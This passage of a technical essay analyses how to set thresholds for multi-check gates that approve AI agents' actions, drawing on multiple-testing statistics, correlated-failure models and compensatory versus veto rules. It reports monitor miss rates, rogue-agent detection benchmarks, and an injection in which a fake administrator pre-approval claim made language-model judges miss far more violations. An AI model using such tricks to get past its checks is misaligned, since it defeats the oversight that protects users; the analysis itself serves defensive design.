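A designer can avoid this by setting the threshold from each action's lowest score. If the scores share a scale and a threshold, the gate holds an action exactly when its lowest score is below the threshold. The designer can record the lowest score of each action in a representative set of acceptable actions and set the threshold at the 5th percentile of those values. If the scores have different scales, the designer first converts each one to its percentile among acceptable actions. If the distribution of the lowest score is known, this method gives exactly the intended rate of false holds, however the scores depend on one another.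 If the distribution is estimated from a small or unrepresentative sample, the actual rate can be higher or lower than intended.

The table applies this to the refund model, assuming the three scores are jointly normal and every pair has the same correlation on acceptable refunds.

| Correlation | False holds with Bonferroni | Threshold for exactly 5% false holds | Each check's miss rate at that threshold |
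|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | −2.12 | 19.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.3% | −2.06 | 17.4% |
| 0.8 | 3.4% | −1.95 | 14.7% |
| 1 | 1.7% | −1.645 | 8.8% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the exact cut-off lowers the miss rate by less than two percentage points compared with Bonferroni. In simulations with two to four outcomes, McMenamin and colleagues similarly found that Bonferroni works well enough at correlations below 0.5 and may be too strict above that. Bonferroni will often be good enough for checks that test different things, such as authorisation and recipient.

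Statisticians call the lowest-score rule the minimum p-value test. *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses* (Pipper, Nordland and Holst, 2025) shows how to estimate the joint distribution from the trial's own data, without further assumptions about how the outcomes are related. It also proposes a different test that combines the estimated effects. When two independent effects are equally large, the minimum p-value test needs about twice as much data as the combined test at very strict significance levels. The combined test has no such advantage when only one effect is present. A gate that combined its scores might also catch more refunds that look slightly wrong in several ways, but it would no longer require every score to clear its own threshold.

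### Why Holm's method adds little

Holm's method improves on Bonferroni when a researcher wants a separate verdict on each hypothesis. For a gate, let a check's p-value be the share of acceptable actions that score at least as low as the proposed one, so a small p-value is a reason for suspicion. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with $a/k$, the next smallest with $a/(k-1)$, and so on up to $a$, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

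Suppose three checks on a refund give p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. With a 5% budget, Bonferroni compares each with 0.0167 and raises one alarm. Holm raises that alarm too, then compares 0.02 with 0.025 and raises a second. The gate holds the refund either way. Holm's first step is the Bonferroni test, so if Bonferroni raises no alarm, neither does Holm. The two methods therefore always agree on whether to hold, and Holm's only advantage is that it can give a reviewer a fuller list of reasons.

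Hochberg's method uses the same cut-offs as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. A refund with p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 passes under Holm's method because 0.02 is above 0.0167, but is held under Hochberg's because the largest p-value is below 0.05. Hochberg's method can detect more, but it relies on an assumption about how the tests are correlated. According to the FDA, it stays within its error limit for independent tests and some positively correlated ones, but can exceed it when tests are negatively correlated.

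### What the correction costs the refund gate

To cap false holds at 5%, the owner lowers each check's alarm rate from 5% to 1.67%, which moves the thresholds from −1.645 to −2.128. A refund that fails a requirement now passes that requirement's check if it scores at least 0.872 standard deviations above the mean for such refunds, so each check's miss rate rises from 8.8% to 19.2%. If the checks err independently, the gate passes 18.5% of refunds with a single fault, up from 7.9%.

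What this means in practice depends on how rare bad refunds are. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds, of which 100 have one fault each:

| Thresholds | Good refunds held | Bad refunds held | Bad refunds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.645 | 1,412 | 92 | 8 |
| −2.128 | 487 | 81 | 19 |

The correction spares 925 honest customers a delay and lets about 11 more bad refunds through. This is worthwhile if one bad refund does less harm than about 87 unnecessary holds. If only one refund in a thousand were bad, the figure would be about 880 holds.

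Each check's miss rate rises with the number of checks. With ten noisy checks sharing the 5% false-hold budget, each would miss 34% of its targets, and with twenty, 42%. Even adding a fourth requirement to the refund gate would raise the miss rate of the existing three from 19.2% to 22.4%. An extra check can't raise the false-pass rate if the old thresholds stay fixed, but a fixed false-hold budget requires loosening them, so a new check for a rare fault could easily do more harm than good.

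### Whether the price is worth paying

The best argument for the correction is that people stop using a gate that holds too much. With the higher thresholds, the refund gate sends about 1,500 cases to its reviewers, and only 6% of them are bad. With the lower ones, it sends about 570, of which 14% are bad. Reviewers who have time for 600 cases will handle the smaller queue properly, but may end up approving most of the larger one without looking. The 7.9% false-pass rate would then understate how many bad refunds go through, because it counts every held one as stopped.

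Some published guards raise far more false alarms than reviewers could handle. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go rogue, includes a static guard that catches 86% of rogue behaviour but has a false-positive rate of 78%. At the benchmark's 8.1% rate of rogue behaviour, 91% of the guard's alerts are false, and *StepShield* calls the guard "operationally useless". False alarms also add up over a task. The detector that flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs would have stopped 69% of the tasks.

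The argument against the correction is that it sacrifices safety for convenience. Family-wise control in a drug trial protects patients from useless drugs, but in a gate it protects customers and staff from interruptions by letting more bad actions through. In the refund gate, the correction more than doubles the miss rates. The equivalent in a drug trial would be to loosen the test on every required endpoint so that good drugs fail less often. The FDA calls that "not acceptable" even for an increase from 5% to 6% or 7%, and recommends a larger trial instead.

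False holds may also do little harm. *Look Before You Leap* points out that an agent can retry or repair a refused action, so a false alarm wastes a step but corrupts nothing. But this isn't true of every gate. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against manipulative conversations, compares two guards. After the first blocked an action, 92% of the affected conversations still reached a safe outcome. In 101 harmless conversations, the second, a checklist, blocked an authorised action and never approved it, and 100 of those conversations failed.

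The objection is right that an owner has no statistical obligation to correct for the number of checks. Whether to set a false-hold budget depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and a gate on small refunds may reasonably have one. A break-even point of 87 holds would be hard to justify for a gate on deleting a customer's only backup. Better checks can reduce both errors at once, so the owner should look for them before lowering any thresholds. In *StepShield*, a language-model judge caught 95% of rogue behaviour with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, better than the static guard on both measures. To keep false holds within 5% and each miss rate at 5%, the refund gate would need the mean scores of good and bad refunds to be 3.77 standard deviations apart instead of 3.

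## Multiplying miss rates, and models of checks that fail together

Another way to reduce both errors is to give a requirement several checks instead of one. Suppose a misdirected refund has to get past three checks on the recipient, and each misses 10% of such refunds independently of the others. All three miss only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of them.

Combining independent checks causes far fewer false holds than tightening a single check. In the refund model, a single check needs a threshold of 0.09 to reach a 0.1% miss rate. That is just above the average score of an acceptable refund, so the check would hold 54% of acceptable refunds. Three independent checks that each miss 10% reach the same miss rate with thresholds of −1.72, and together they hold 12% of acceptable refunds.

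Multiplying miss rates also reduces the testing needed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in a thousand takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. A gate would therefore have to catch every one of about 4,600 labelled unacceptable actions. A few hundred are enough to estimate a 10% miss rate for each check, and multiplying the estimates would then give the miss rate for the whole gate. According to Yang, this reasoning is the usual justification for stacking rules and language-model judges in front of an agent. By this calculation, a rule layer that misses 13.4% of bad actions and a judge that misses 10.5% would together miss about 1.4%.

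Multiplying miss rates works only if the checks fail independently. In an example from Zio (2025), a set of lecture slides on dependent failures, fifteen components run in parallel and each fails with probability 0.2. If they failed independently, all fifteen would fail together about 3 times in 100 billion. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 times, the system fails at least that often, which is about 300,000 times as often. Similarly, if three checks on a refund's recipient all read the same customer record and the record is wrong, all three will approve the wrong account.

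### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tested the multiplication argument in the 1980s. In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and the system acts on the majority's output. The method was expensive, so it was used mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

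In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities in Virginia and California write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program. The program decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. All 27 then ran on one million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

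Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one California version failed on all of them. If those two had failed independently, less than one shared failure would be expected.

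Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. At least two handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

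Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this application because the programs were short, students wrote them, and the experiment used only one problem. Redundancy still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that the average system built from three of the versions with a two-out-of-three vote was ten times as reliable as the average single version, although some of these systems were worse than some of the single versions.

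### Difficulty alone makes checks miss together

People who never communicate can still fail on the same cases if some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved a version of this for programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, and their theorem applies directly to checks.

Imagine all the checks that a competent team might build for some fault, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that would miss the unacceptable action $x$. This is the action's *difficulty*. The average miss rate over a random unacceptable action $X$ is $m=E[\theta(X)]$. Now two teams each build a check independently. On any particular action $x$, both checks miss with probability $\theta(x)^2$, because neither team's choices affect the other's. Averaging over actions gives

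$$P(\text{both miss})=E[\theta(X)^2]=m^2+\mathrm{Var}[\theta(X)].$$

The first term is the product of the miss rates, as in the multiplication argument, and the second is never negative. Two independently built checks therefore miss together more often than that product, unless every unacceptable action is equally difficult to catch. Low miss rates don't remove the excess, because it depends on how much the difficulty varies.

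Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the condition is picked at random. Each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26% of the time, not the 25% you get by multiplying. Seeing tails on one coin makes the 60% condition more likely, which makes tails on the other coin more likely too.

With refunds, the effect can be much larger. Suppose 90% of misdirected refunds go to strangers, and a newly built check has a 5% chance of missing each one. The other 10% go to relatives with the same surname, and the check has a 55% chance of missing each of those. The average miss rate is 10%. Two checks both miss 3.25% of misdirected refunds, over three times the 1% predicted by multiplying the average rates, and three checks all miss 1.7% instead of 0.1%. Almost all of the joint misses are refunds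 to relatives, and each extra check only roughly halves the number of those that get through.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a version fails on average twice in 10,000 runs, and the goal is a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. They also show that adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable if more than half of all versions would fail on certain inputs. That can't happen to a gate in which any one check can hold an action.

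The theorem is about averages over all the checks that teams might have built, and a particular pair may do better or worse. The usual measure for a particular pair is the correlation between their misses, written $\varphi$ (phi). It satisfies

$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

When $\varphi=0$, the two checks miss together as often as they would if their misses were independent. In the example with relatives, the average joint miss rate corresponds to $\varphi=0.25$.

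A value well below 1 can still mean complete overlap. As Yang notes, if $m_1\le m_2$ the largest possible value is

$$\varphi_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{m_1(1-m_2)}{m_2(1-m_1)}}.$$

If two checks have miss rates of 5% and 20%, the correlation between their misses can be at most 0.46. A pair with that correlation might look only moderately dependent, but the weaker check would add nothing, because it misses everything that the better one misses.

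### Making the checks different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams draw on the same range of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the methods differ. Each method then has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$, and the same averaging gives

$$P(\text{both miss})=m_Am_B+\mathrm{Cov}[\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)].$$

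Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the actions that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two checks together miss less often than they would if they failed independently.

Suppose half of all misdirected refunds go to the customer's relatives and half to colleagues who share the customer's company card. A check that compares names misses 18% of the refunds to relatives and 2% of those to colleagues, and a check that compares payment cards does the reverse. Each check misses 10% of misdirected refunds overall, and together they miss 0.36%. Two independently built name checks would together miss 1.64%.

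When several methods are equally good, using them evenly also helps. Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, five checks drawn from three methods do best when split two, two and one rather than three, one and one. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that a pair with one version built using method A and the other using method B can be worse than two versions built using A, if B is unreliable enough. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mixed pair is never worse than the worse of the two same-method pairs.

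There is little evidence outside theory that pairs of checks fail together less often than independent checks would. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in Knight and Leveson's experimental data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues consider the second experiment contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. In practice, diversity should bring the joint miss rate closer to the product of the individual miss rates, but someone still has to measure how close.

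Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft because separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Similarly, two teams that build a gate without talking to each other may write very different checks for the recipient and both forget to check whether the customer returned the goods.

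### Common causes

Difficulty that varies from action to action is hard to observe, so reliability engineers usually work with simpler models. The simplest separates a component's failures into its own and those with a common cause that disables the whole group. The *beta factor*, $\beta$, is the share of failures that have a common cause. Applied to $k$ checks that each miss a fraction $m$ of bad actions, the model gives approximately

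$$P(\text{all miss})\approx\beta m+\big((1-\beta)m\big)^k.$$

The second term shrinks quickly as $k$ grows, but the first doesn't depend on $k$. Three checks with $m=10\%$ and $\beta=0.43$ would together miss 4.3% of bad actions.

The beta factor model assumes that a failure affects either one component or the whole group. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says plant operators have mostly replaced it with a model that has more parameters. For three components, the extra parameter is $\gamma$, the probability that a cause that has affected two of them also affects the third. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 in the same example, the three checks miss 2.4% together instead of 4.3%. The handbook says the beta factor is still useful when information on common causes is scarce, as it will be for most new gates.

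Common causes can also affect equipment that looks diverse. Some nuclear plants have emergency feedwater pumps with different kinds of drive, so that one problem should not stop them all. In 1998, at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the packing failed in both a motor-driven and a turbine-driven pump. The handbook also warns that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. Similarly, judges bought from two vendors may fail together, since both models may have learned from much the same text.

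### Correlated scores and their tails

The beta factor treats a miss as a yes-or-no event. A model of the scores can also predict what happens when the thresholds move. Modelers usually treat the scores of unacceptable actions as jointly normal, with a correlation $\rho$ between each pair. The correlation $\varphi$ between misses then follows from $\rho$ and the thresholds, and is usually much smaller than $\rho$. When each check misses 10% of unacceptable actions, a score correlation of about 0.72 produces $\varphi=0.43$, the median that Yang measured between pairs of language-model judges.

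The normal model gives optimistic estimates for strict thresholds. With $\rho=0.72$ and 10% miss rates, an action that gets past one check has a 49% chance of getting past the other. If the owner tightens both checks until each misses 1%, the chance falls to 29%, and at 0.1% it is 18%. For any correlation below 1, the chance keeps falling towards zero as the checks get stricter, so the model implies that when one sufficiently strict check misses an action, the other will almost always catch it.

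That may be wrong. Some actions could get very high scores on every check at once, for example because an attacker wrote them for that purpose. A *copula* lets a designer model this separately. It converts each score to its percentile and describes only how the percentiles depend on one another, so the same individual scores can have different kinds of dependence. Correlated normal scores have a normal copula. The *t copula* starts from the same normal scores but divides all of an action's scores by one shared random number. When that number happens to be small, all the scores become extreme together. The chance that the second check misses, given that the first did, then approaches

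$$\lambda=2\,T_{\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $T_{\nu+1}$ is the distribution function of Student's $t$ with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom, and a smaller $\nu$ means heavier tails. With $\rho=0.72$ and $\nu=4$, the limit is 41%, however strict the thresholds.

Telling these two copulas apart at a 10% miss rate would take a very large labelled set, but at 0.1% one predicts more than twice as many joint misses as the other. A designer who measures the correlation at lenient thresholds and then tightens them is relying on a barely tested assumption about the tails, and should count joint misses again at the new thresholds.

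### Opposite effects on the two error rates

Correlation increases one of the gate's errors and reduces the other. For normal scores, this follows from an inequality that David Slepian proved in 1962. Keep the mean and variance of each score fixed and raise any of the correlations between them. Then the probability

$$P(S_1\ge t_1,\dots,S_k\ge t_k)$$

can't fall. This is the probability that the gate passes an action. Among unacceptable actions, a higher value means more false passes. Among acceptable ones, it means fewer false holds.

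If three repeated checks each miss 10% of unacceptable actions, a score correlation of 0.72 raises their joint miss rate from 0.1% to 3.2%. If each has a 5% alarm rate on acceptable actions, the same correlation on those actions lowers their combined false-hold rate from 14.3% to 10.1%. Correlation does much less harm when the checks test separate requirements. In the original refund gate, it could only raise the pass rate of a refund with one fault from 7.9% to 8.8%.

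Slepian's inequality applies only to normal scores, but variation in difficulty has an effect in the same direction, because the average of $\theta^k$ is never below $m^k$. The same reasoning applies to acceptable actions that differ in how often they set off alarms.

False holds depend on the correlation between the checks' false alarms on acceptable actions, and false passes depend on the correlation between their misses on unacceptable ones. Ideally, the checks would raise false alarms on the same few odd-looking refunds and never miss the same unacceptable one. The two correlations may differ, so a designer has to estimate each from its own labelled set. Yang does this by counting joint misses only among 560 actions that should be blocked, and joint alarms only among those that should be allowed.

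Pooling good and bad actions distorts the correlation, as pooling did in the simulated drug trials. For example, two checks for the same fault might have scores that average 0 on good actions and −3 on bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation within either group. The pooled correlation between their scores is 0.69 in a test set that is half bad, but 0.08 in traffic with 1% bad actions. Both values depend only on how well the checks separate good actions from bad ones and on the share of actions that are bad.

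### A shared-shock gate in numbers

A small model shows both effects together. For each action, with probability $c$, a single random draw decides the outcome of every check, and otherwise each check has its own draw. Each check still misses a fraction $m$ of bad actions and raises an alarm on a fraction $h$ of good ones, so

$$P(\text{all miss})=cm+(1-c)m^k,$$

$$P(\text{false hold})=ch+(1-c)\big(1-(1-h)^k\big).$$

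For two checks, the joint miss rate exceeds $m^2$ by $c\,m(1-m)$, so $\varphi = c$. The model is also a special case of Eckhardt and Lee's. With $m=10\%$ and $c=0.43$, it is as if all possible checks missed the same 4.3% of bad actions and caught the same 38.7%, and each check independently had a 10% chance of missing each action in the remaining 57%.

The table uses these values with $h=5\%$ and, for simplicity, the same $c$ for both kinds of action. The column for normal scores uses a correlation of 0.72, which gives every pair of checks the same joint miss rate as in the shared-shock model.

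| Checks | All miss: independent | All miss: shared shock | All miss: normal scores | False holds: independent | False holds: shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 14.3% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 22.6% | 15.0% |
| 10 | $10^{-8}$% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 40.1% | 25.0% |

Under the shared shock, the second check halves the miss rate and the third lowers it by another half a percentage point. More checks can't get the rate below $cm$, or 4.3%, but each one adds false holds. Going from three checks to ten reduces false passes by less than a tenth of a percentage point and raises false holds from 10.3% to 25%.

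After enough checks, tightening one check becomes better than adding another. In the refund model, a check that misses 10% has an alarm rate of 4.3%. Two of these with $c=0.43$ hold 6.6% of acceptable refunds, while a single check tightened to the pair's miss rate would hold 9.0%, so the second check is worth having. Three checks hold 8.9%, still slightly less than the 9.9% held by a single check tightened to match their miss rate. Four checks hold 11.0%, more than the 10.0% held by an equivalent single check.

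The shared-shock and normal columns agree for two checks but differ for three or more, although every pair of checks has the same correlation in both. Three checks have eight possible patterns of misses and catches. Fixing the probabilities of those patterns takes seven numbers, and three miss rates and three correlations supply only six. With 10% miss rates and $\varphi=0.43$ for every pair, the rate at which all three miss could be anything from 0 to 4.9%. Eckhardt and Lee criticised an earlier model of redundant software for building everything up from pairs, and doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. For three or more checks, the designer needs to count how often all of them miss the same action.

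If the shared-shock model is roughly right, reducing $c$ lowers the combined miss rate far more than adding checks does. Two checks with $c=0.1$ would together miss 1.9% of bad actions, less than half the rate for ten checks with $c=0.43$.

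## Combining the scores or giving each check a veto

A conjunctive gate uses each score only to decide whether its check passes, so a refund that barely clears three thresholds gets the same treatment as one that clears them easily. The main alternative is to add the scores up and apply one threshold to the total:

$$\text{pass if}\quad w_1S_1+\dots+w_kS_k\ \ge\ t,\qquad w_i>0.$$

A rule that combines the scores is *compensatory*, because a high score on one check can make up for a low score on another. A conjunctive gate gives every check a veto, so it is *non-compensatory*. Zabolotnii notes that both kinds of rule are familiar from research on how people choose. A tenant who accepts a long commute in return for a low rent is expressing a preference, but a gate that trades scores in this way could send a refund to the wrong customer because a high score for authorisation outweighed a low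 score for the customer's identity.

Adding up the scores is most justified when all the checks test for the same fault, while vetoes are most justified when each check tests a separate requirement.

### The best rule for a single fault

Let $f_0(s)$ be the probability density of the scores $s=(s_1,\dots,s_k)$ among acceptable refunds, and $f_1(s)$ their density among refunds with a particular fault. The *likelihood ratio* $f_1(s)/f_0(s)$ is how many times as common those scores are among the faulty refunds as among the acceptable ones. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a gate that holds a refund whenever this ratio exceeds some constant $c$ catches at least as many faulty refunds as any other rule whose false-hold rate is no higher.

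The proof compares $H$, the set of scores that the likelihood-ratio rule holds, with $H'$, the set that a rival rule holds. Wherever only the first rule holds, $f_1>cf_0$. Wherever only the rival holds, $f_1\le cf_0$. Writing $P_1$ and $P_0$ for probabilities among bad and acceptable refunds,

$$P_1(H)-P_1(H')\ \ge\ c\,\big[P_0(H)-P_0(H')\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the lemma to guardrails for agents. No ensemble or wrapper that uses the same or coarser information can beat the likelihood ratio. Pass/fail results are a coarser version of the scores, so a conjunctive gate can at best match the likelihood-ratio rule. The same result holds in medical screening, where *Combining several screening tests* shows that the probability of disease given all of a patient's markers is the best score to threshold, whatever false-positive rate the programme accepts.

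When checks err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. In the refund model, a score of $S_i$ adds $-3S_i-4.5$ to the log ratio. The best rule for three repeated checks is therefore to hold a refund when the unweighted sum of its scores is too low. If the gate may hold 5% of acceptable refunds, this rule passes 0.019% of bad ones, while three separate thresholds pass 0.68%, about 36 times as many.

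Most of that advantage disappears when the checks tend to make the same errors. When the scores have a correlation of 0.72 in both populations, the sum misses 4.6% of bad refunds, compared with 6.0% for separate thresholds.

### Why separate requirements change the answer

In the original refund gate, a refund with one fault scores low on only one of the three checks. The other two scores are unrelated to the fault and add noise to the sum. At a 5% false-hold rate, a gate that sums the scores passes 47% of these refunds, and the conjunctive gate passes 18%.

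The Neyman–Pearson lemma still applies, but the likelihood ratio is no longer a function of the plain sum. If the three faults are equally common and never occur together, it is proportional to

$$e^{-3S_1}+e^{-3S_2}+e^{-3S_3}.$$

The lowest score largely determines this total. For scores of −2, 0 and 0, the terms are 403, 1 and 1, so perfect scores on the other two checks would lower the total only from 405 to 403. The best rule therefore gives each check a veto, since a low enough score on any one of them holds the refund whatever the others are.

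The likelihood-ratio rule differs from the conjunctive gate mainly on near misses. Two scores of −1.9 and one of 0 give a total of 599, while a single score of −2.12 (the conjunctive gate's threshold for 5% false holds) gives 580. The likelihood-ratio rule therefore rates the refund with two near misses as slightly more suspicious, although the conjunctive gate would pass it.

This is consistent with Lehmann's theorem, under which the conjunction is the best monotone rule. The theorem limits the false-pass rate for every kind of bad product, whereas the likelihood ratio above is best for one mix of faults and may no longer be best if the agent starts making different mistakes.

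### What a combined test of a drug proves

Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, compared the two approaches in simulated drug trials. Each trial had 32 patients, who took both the drug and a placebo at different times, and measured two outcomes. The co-primary analysis required a significant effect on both. The alternative, a *global statistical test*, averages the outcomes' z-scores and adjusts for the correlation $\rho$ between them:

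$$\text{global statistic}=\frac{\bar z}{\sqrt{\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big)/k}}.$$

In one setting, the drug improved the two outcomes by 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations, and the outcomes had a correlation of 0.4. The co-primary analysis succeeded in 66% of trials and the global test in 91%. Separate tests of the two outcomes would have succeeded in 86% and 72% of trials. The global test's advantage was smaller when the outcomes were more strongly correlated. With an effect of 0.5 on both outcomes, the global test succeeded in 95% of trials and the co-primary analysis in 77% at a correlation of 0.4, compared with 88% and 83% at a correlation of 0.9.

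However, success on both outcomes is evidence that the drug works on each, while success on the global test is evidence that it works on average. When the drug improved only one outcome, the global test succeeded in 41% of trials and the co-primary analysis in 5%. All of these successes are errors if patients need both benefits.

Dickson and colleagues consider co-primary analysis unfairly strict because, when the outcomes had a correlation of 0.4, a drug that helped neither passed only 0.7% of the time rather than the intended 5%. But a drug that helped just one outcome passed 5% of the time, as Berger's worst case predicts.

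Averaging can also hide a strong signal. In one of their worked examples, the first of three outcomes has a p-value of 0.049, the other two show no effect, and the combined p-value is 0.39. A gate that averages its scores can likewise miss a clear alarm from the customer check when the authorisation and amount look normal.

### Whether one requirement can make up for another

In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, Lavi (2026) argues for vetoes using the example of an AI system that proposes to disable a user's account on a platform. The account has drawn repeated automated flags and resembles known malicious ones, and the model's confidence is high. Together these signals clear the score threshold, but nobody has verified the context, and the cause might be a compromised device or a coordinated campaign of false reports. More flags of the same kind would not supply that verification.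 Lavi's *Right-to-Act* rule therefore lets a decision run only if it meets every required condition. Otherwise, the system defers it, escalates it or requests more information.

Lavi also proves that such a rule is not equivalent to a weighted score. An action that fails one required condition can still pass under the score if its other signals reach the threshold on their own, but it cannot pass under the Right-to-Act rule.

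The proof assumes that the other signals *can* reach the threshold on their own, which depends on the settings. Lavi goes on to claim that no choice of weights can guarantee vetoes unless the system becomes an explicit set of hard constraints, and this is too strong. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, made a similar claim in an early draft and withdrew it after a reviewer found a counterexample. With three scores between 0 and 1, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.5, any action with a zero score has a total of at most 2 and cannot pass. More generally, if the weights add up to $W$, a weighted sum can pass an action with a zero score if and only if

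$$t\ \le\ W-\min_i w_i .$$

The counterexample works only because a failed check scores exactly zero. Suppose instead that each check has a threshold of 0.75 and the sum keeps its threshold of 2.5. An action that scores 1, 1 and 0.5 totals 2.5 and passes, despite failing the third check. An action that scores 0.8 on every check totals 2.4 and is held, despite passing all three. Changing the weights can't remove both kinds of disagreement, because the boundary between passes and holds is a flat plane for a weighted sum but a corner when every check must pass.

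Compensation also gives an attacker a choice of which score to raise. Ray added a short claim of administrator pre-approval to the text that language-model judges read. At a fixed threshold, the share of violations missed then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. In a weighted sum, a fake approval like this could raise the authorisation score enough to offset a low customer score, even if it had no effect on the customer check. To get past a conjunctive gate, the attacker would have to raise the customer score too.

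Weights across requirements can still be useful, and Besanson suggests using them to choose among actions that have already met every hard requirement. An agent with two permissible ways to compensate a customer could use a weighted score to pick the cheaper or faster one.

### The 174 constructed cases

Zabolotnii tested the two rules on 174 file changes that a coding agent might propose. The tests were part of a proposal for a *Runtime Assurance Contract*, a policy under which scores may help route a task but cannot override a failed mandatory check. Half of the changes contained a planted fault, such as a hidden credential, a path leading outside the permitted folder or a disabled test, and the rest were harmless controls. Of the 87 faults, 63 called for blocking and 24 for human review.

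Both rules used the same three yes-or-no alarms. The weighted sum assigned them 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocked a change when the total reached 0.6. These settings came from an introductory example in a vendor's documentation. The vendor's guardrails guide sets a separate threshold for each hazard.

| Rule | Passed, should have been blocked (of 63) | Passed, needed review (of 24) | Harmless changes held (of 87) |
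|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, published example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Conjunction | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At the example settings, no single alarm could stop a change, because the largest weight was below the threshold of 0.6. The seven faults that the sum caught each set off two alarms, with weights of 0.45 and 0.25. When Zabolotnii lowered the threshold to 0.05, the sum gave the same result as the conjunction in every case.

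The condition for agreement is easy to prove. Let $m_i=1$ if check $i$ raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. The conjunction holds an action if any $m_i$ is 1, and the weighted sum holds it if $\sum_i w_im_i\ge\tau$, where $\tau>0$. Assume that for each check, the test set contains an action that sets off that check alone. Then the two rules agree on every action if and only if

$$\tau\ \le\ \min_i w_i .$$

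If every weight is at least $\tau$, any single alarm brings the total to at least $\tau$, so both the sum and the conjunction hold the action. With no alarms the total is 0, and both pass it. If some weight $w_j$ is below $\tau$, an action that sets off only check $j$ passes the sum but not the conjunction. Requiring every weight to be at least $\tau$ is Besanson's condition expressed in terms of risk instead of safety. Of the 114 combinations of weights and thresholds that Zabolotnii tried, only the 30 that satisfied this condition matched the conjunction.

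The zeros in the table overstate how good the checks are, because the conjunction passed 7 of the 24 faults that needed review on the first run, and Zabolotnii then improved the checks using those cases. The 124 blind-written cases are a better test. Of the 79 faults in that set, the conjunction and the tuned sum passed the same 35, while the sum at the example settings passed 78. The conjunction and the tuned sum also held the same 1 of the 45 harmless changes.

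Of the 35, two came from a defect in the test set-up, eleven were placeholder credentials that the scanner ignores on purpose, and six were weakened tests that another part of the system was supposed to catch. The other 16 were faults that the checks should have covered, or 26% of the 62 such faults. They included seven real-looking credentials, some hidden in connection addresses or split across lines, and eight ways of switching off tests. No weighting or veto could have stopped these 16, because no check raised an alarm.

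The study is good evidence that a badly chosen threshold can disable a weighted sum. It can't show whether adding up scores helps with a single fault, because yes-or-no alarms don't record near misses that could be combined.

### Sums within requirements, vetoes between them

A gate can combine its evidence on each requirement and still insist that every requirement be met. If $G_r$ is the set of checks for requirement $r$, the hybrid rule is

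$$\text{pass if}\quad \sum_{i\in G_r}w_iS_i\ \ge\ t_r\quad\text{for every requirement } r.$$

Berger's guarantee covers this rule. It needs each requirement's test to keep its false-pass rate within $\alpha$, but doesn't restrict how the test uses its evidence.

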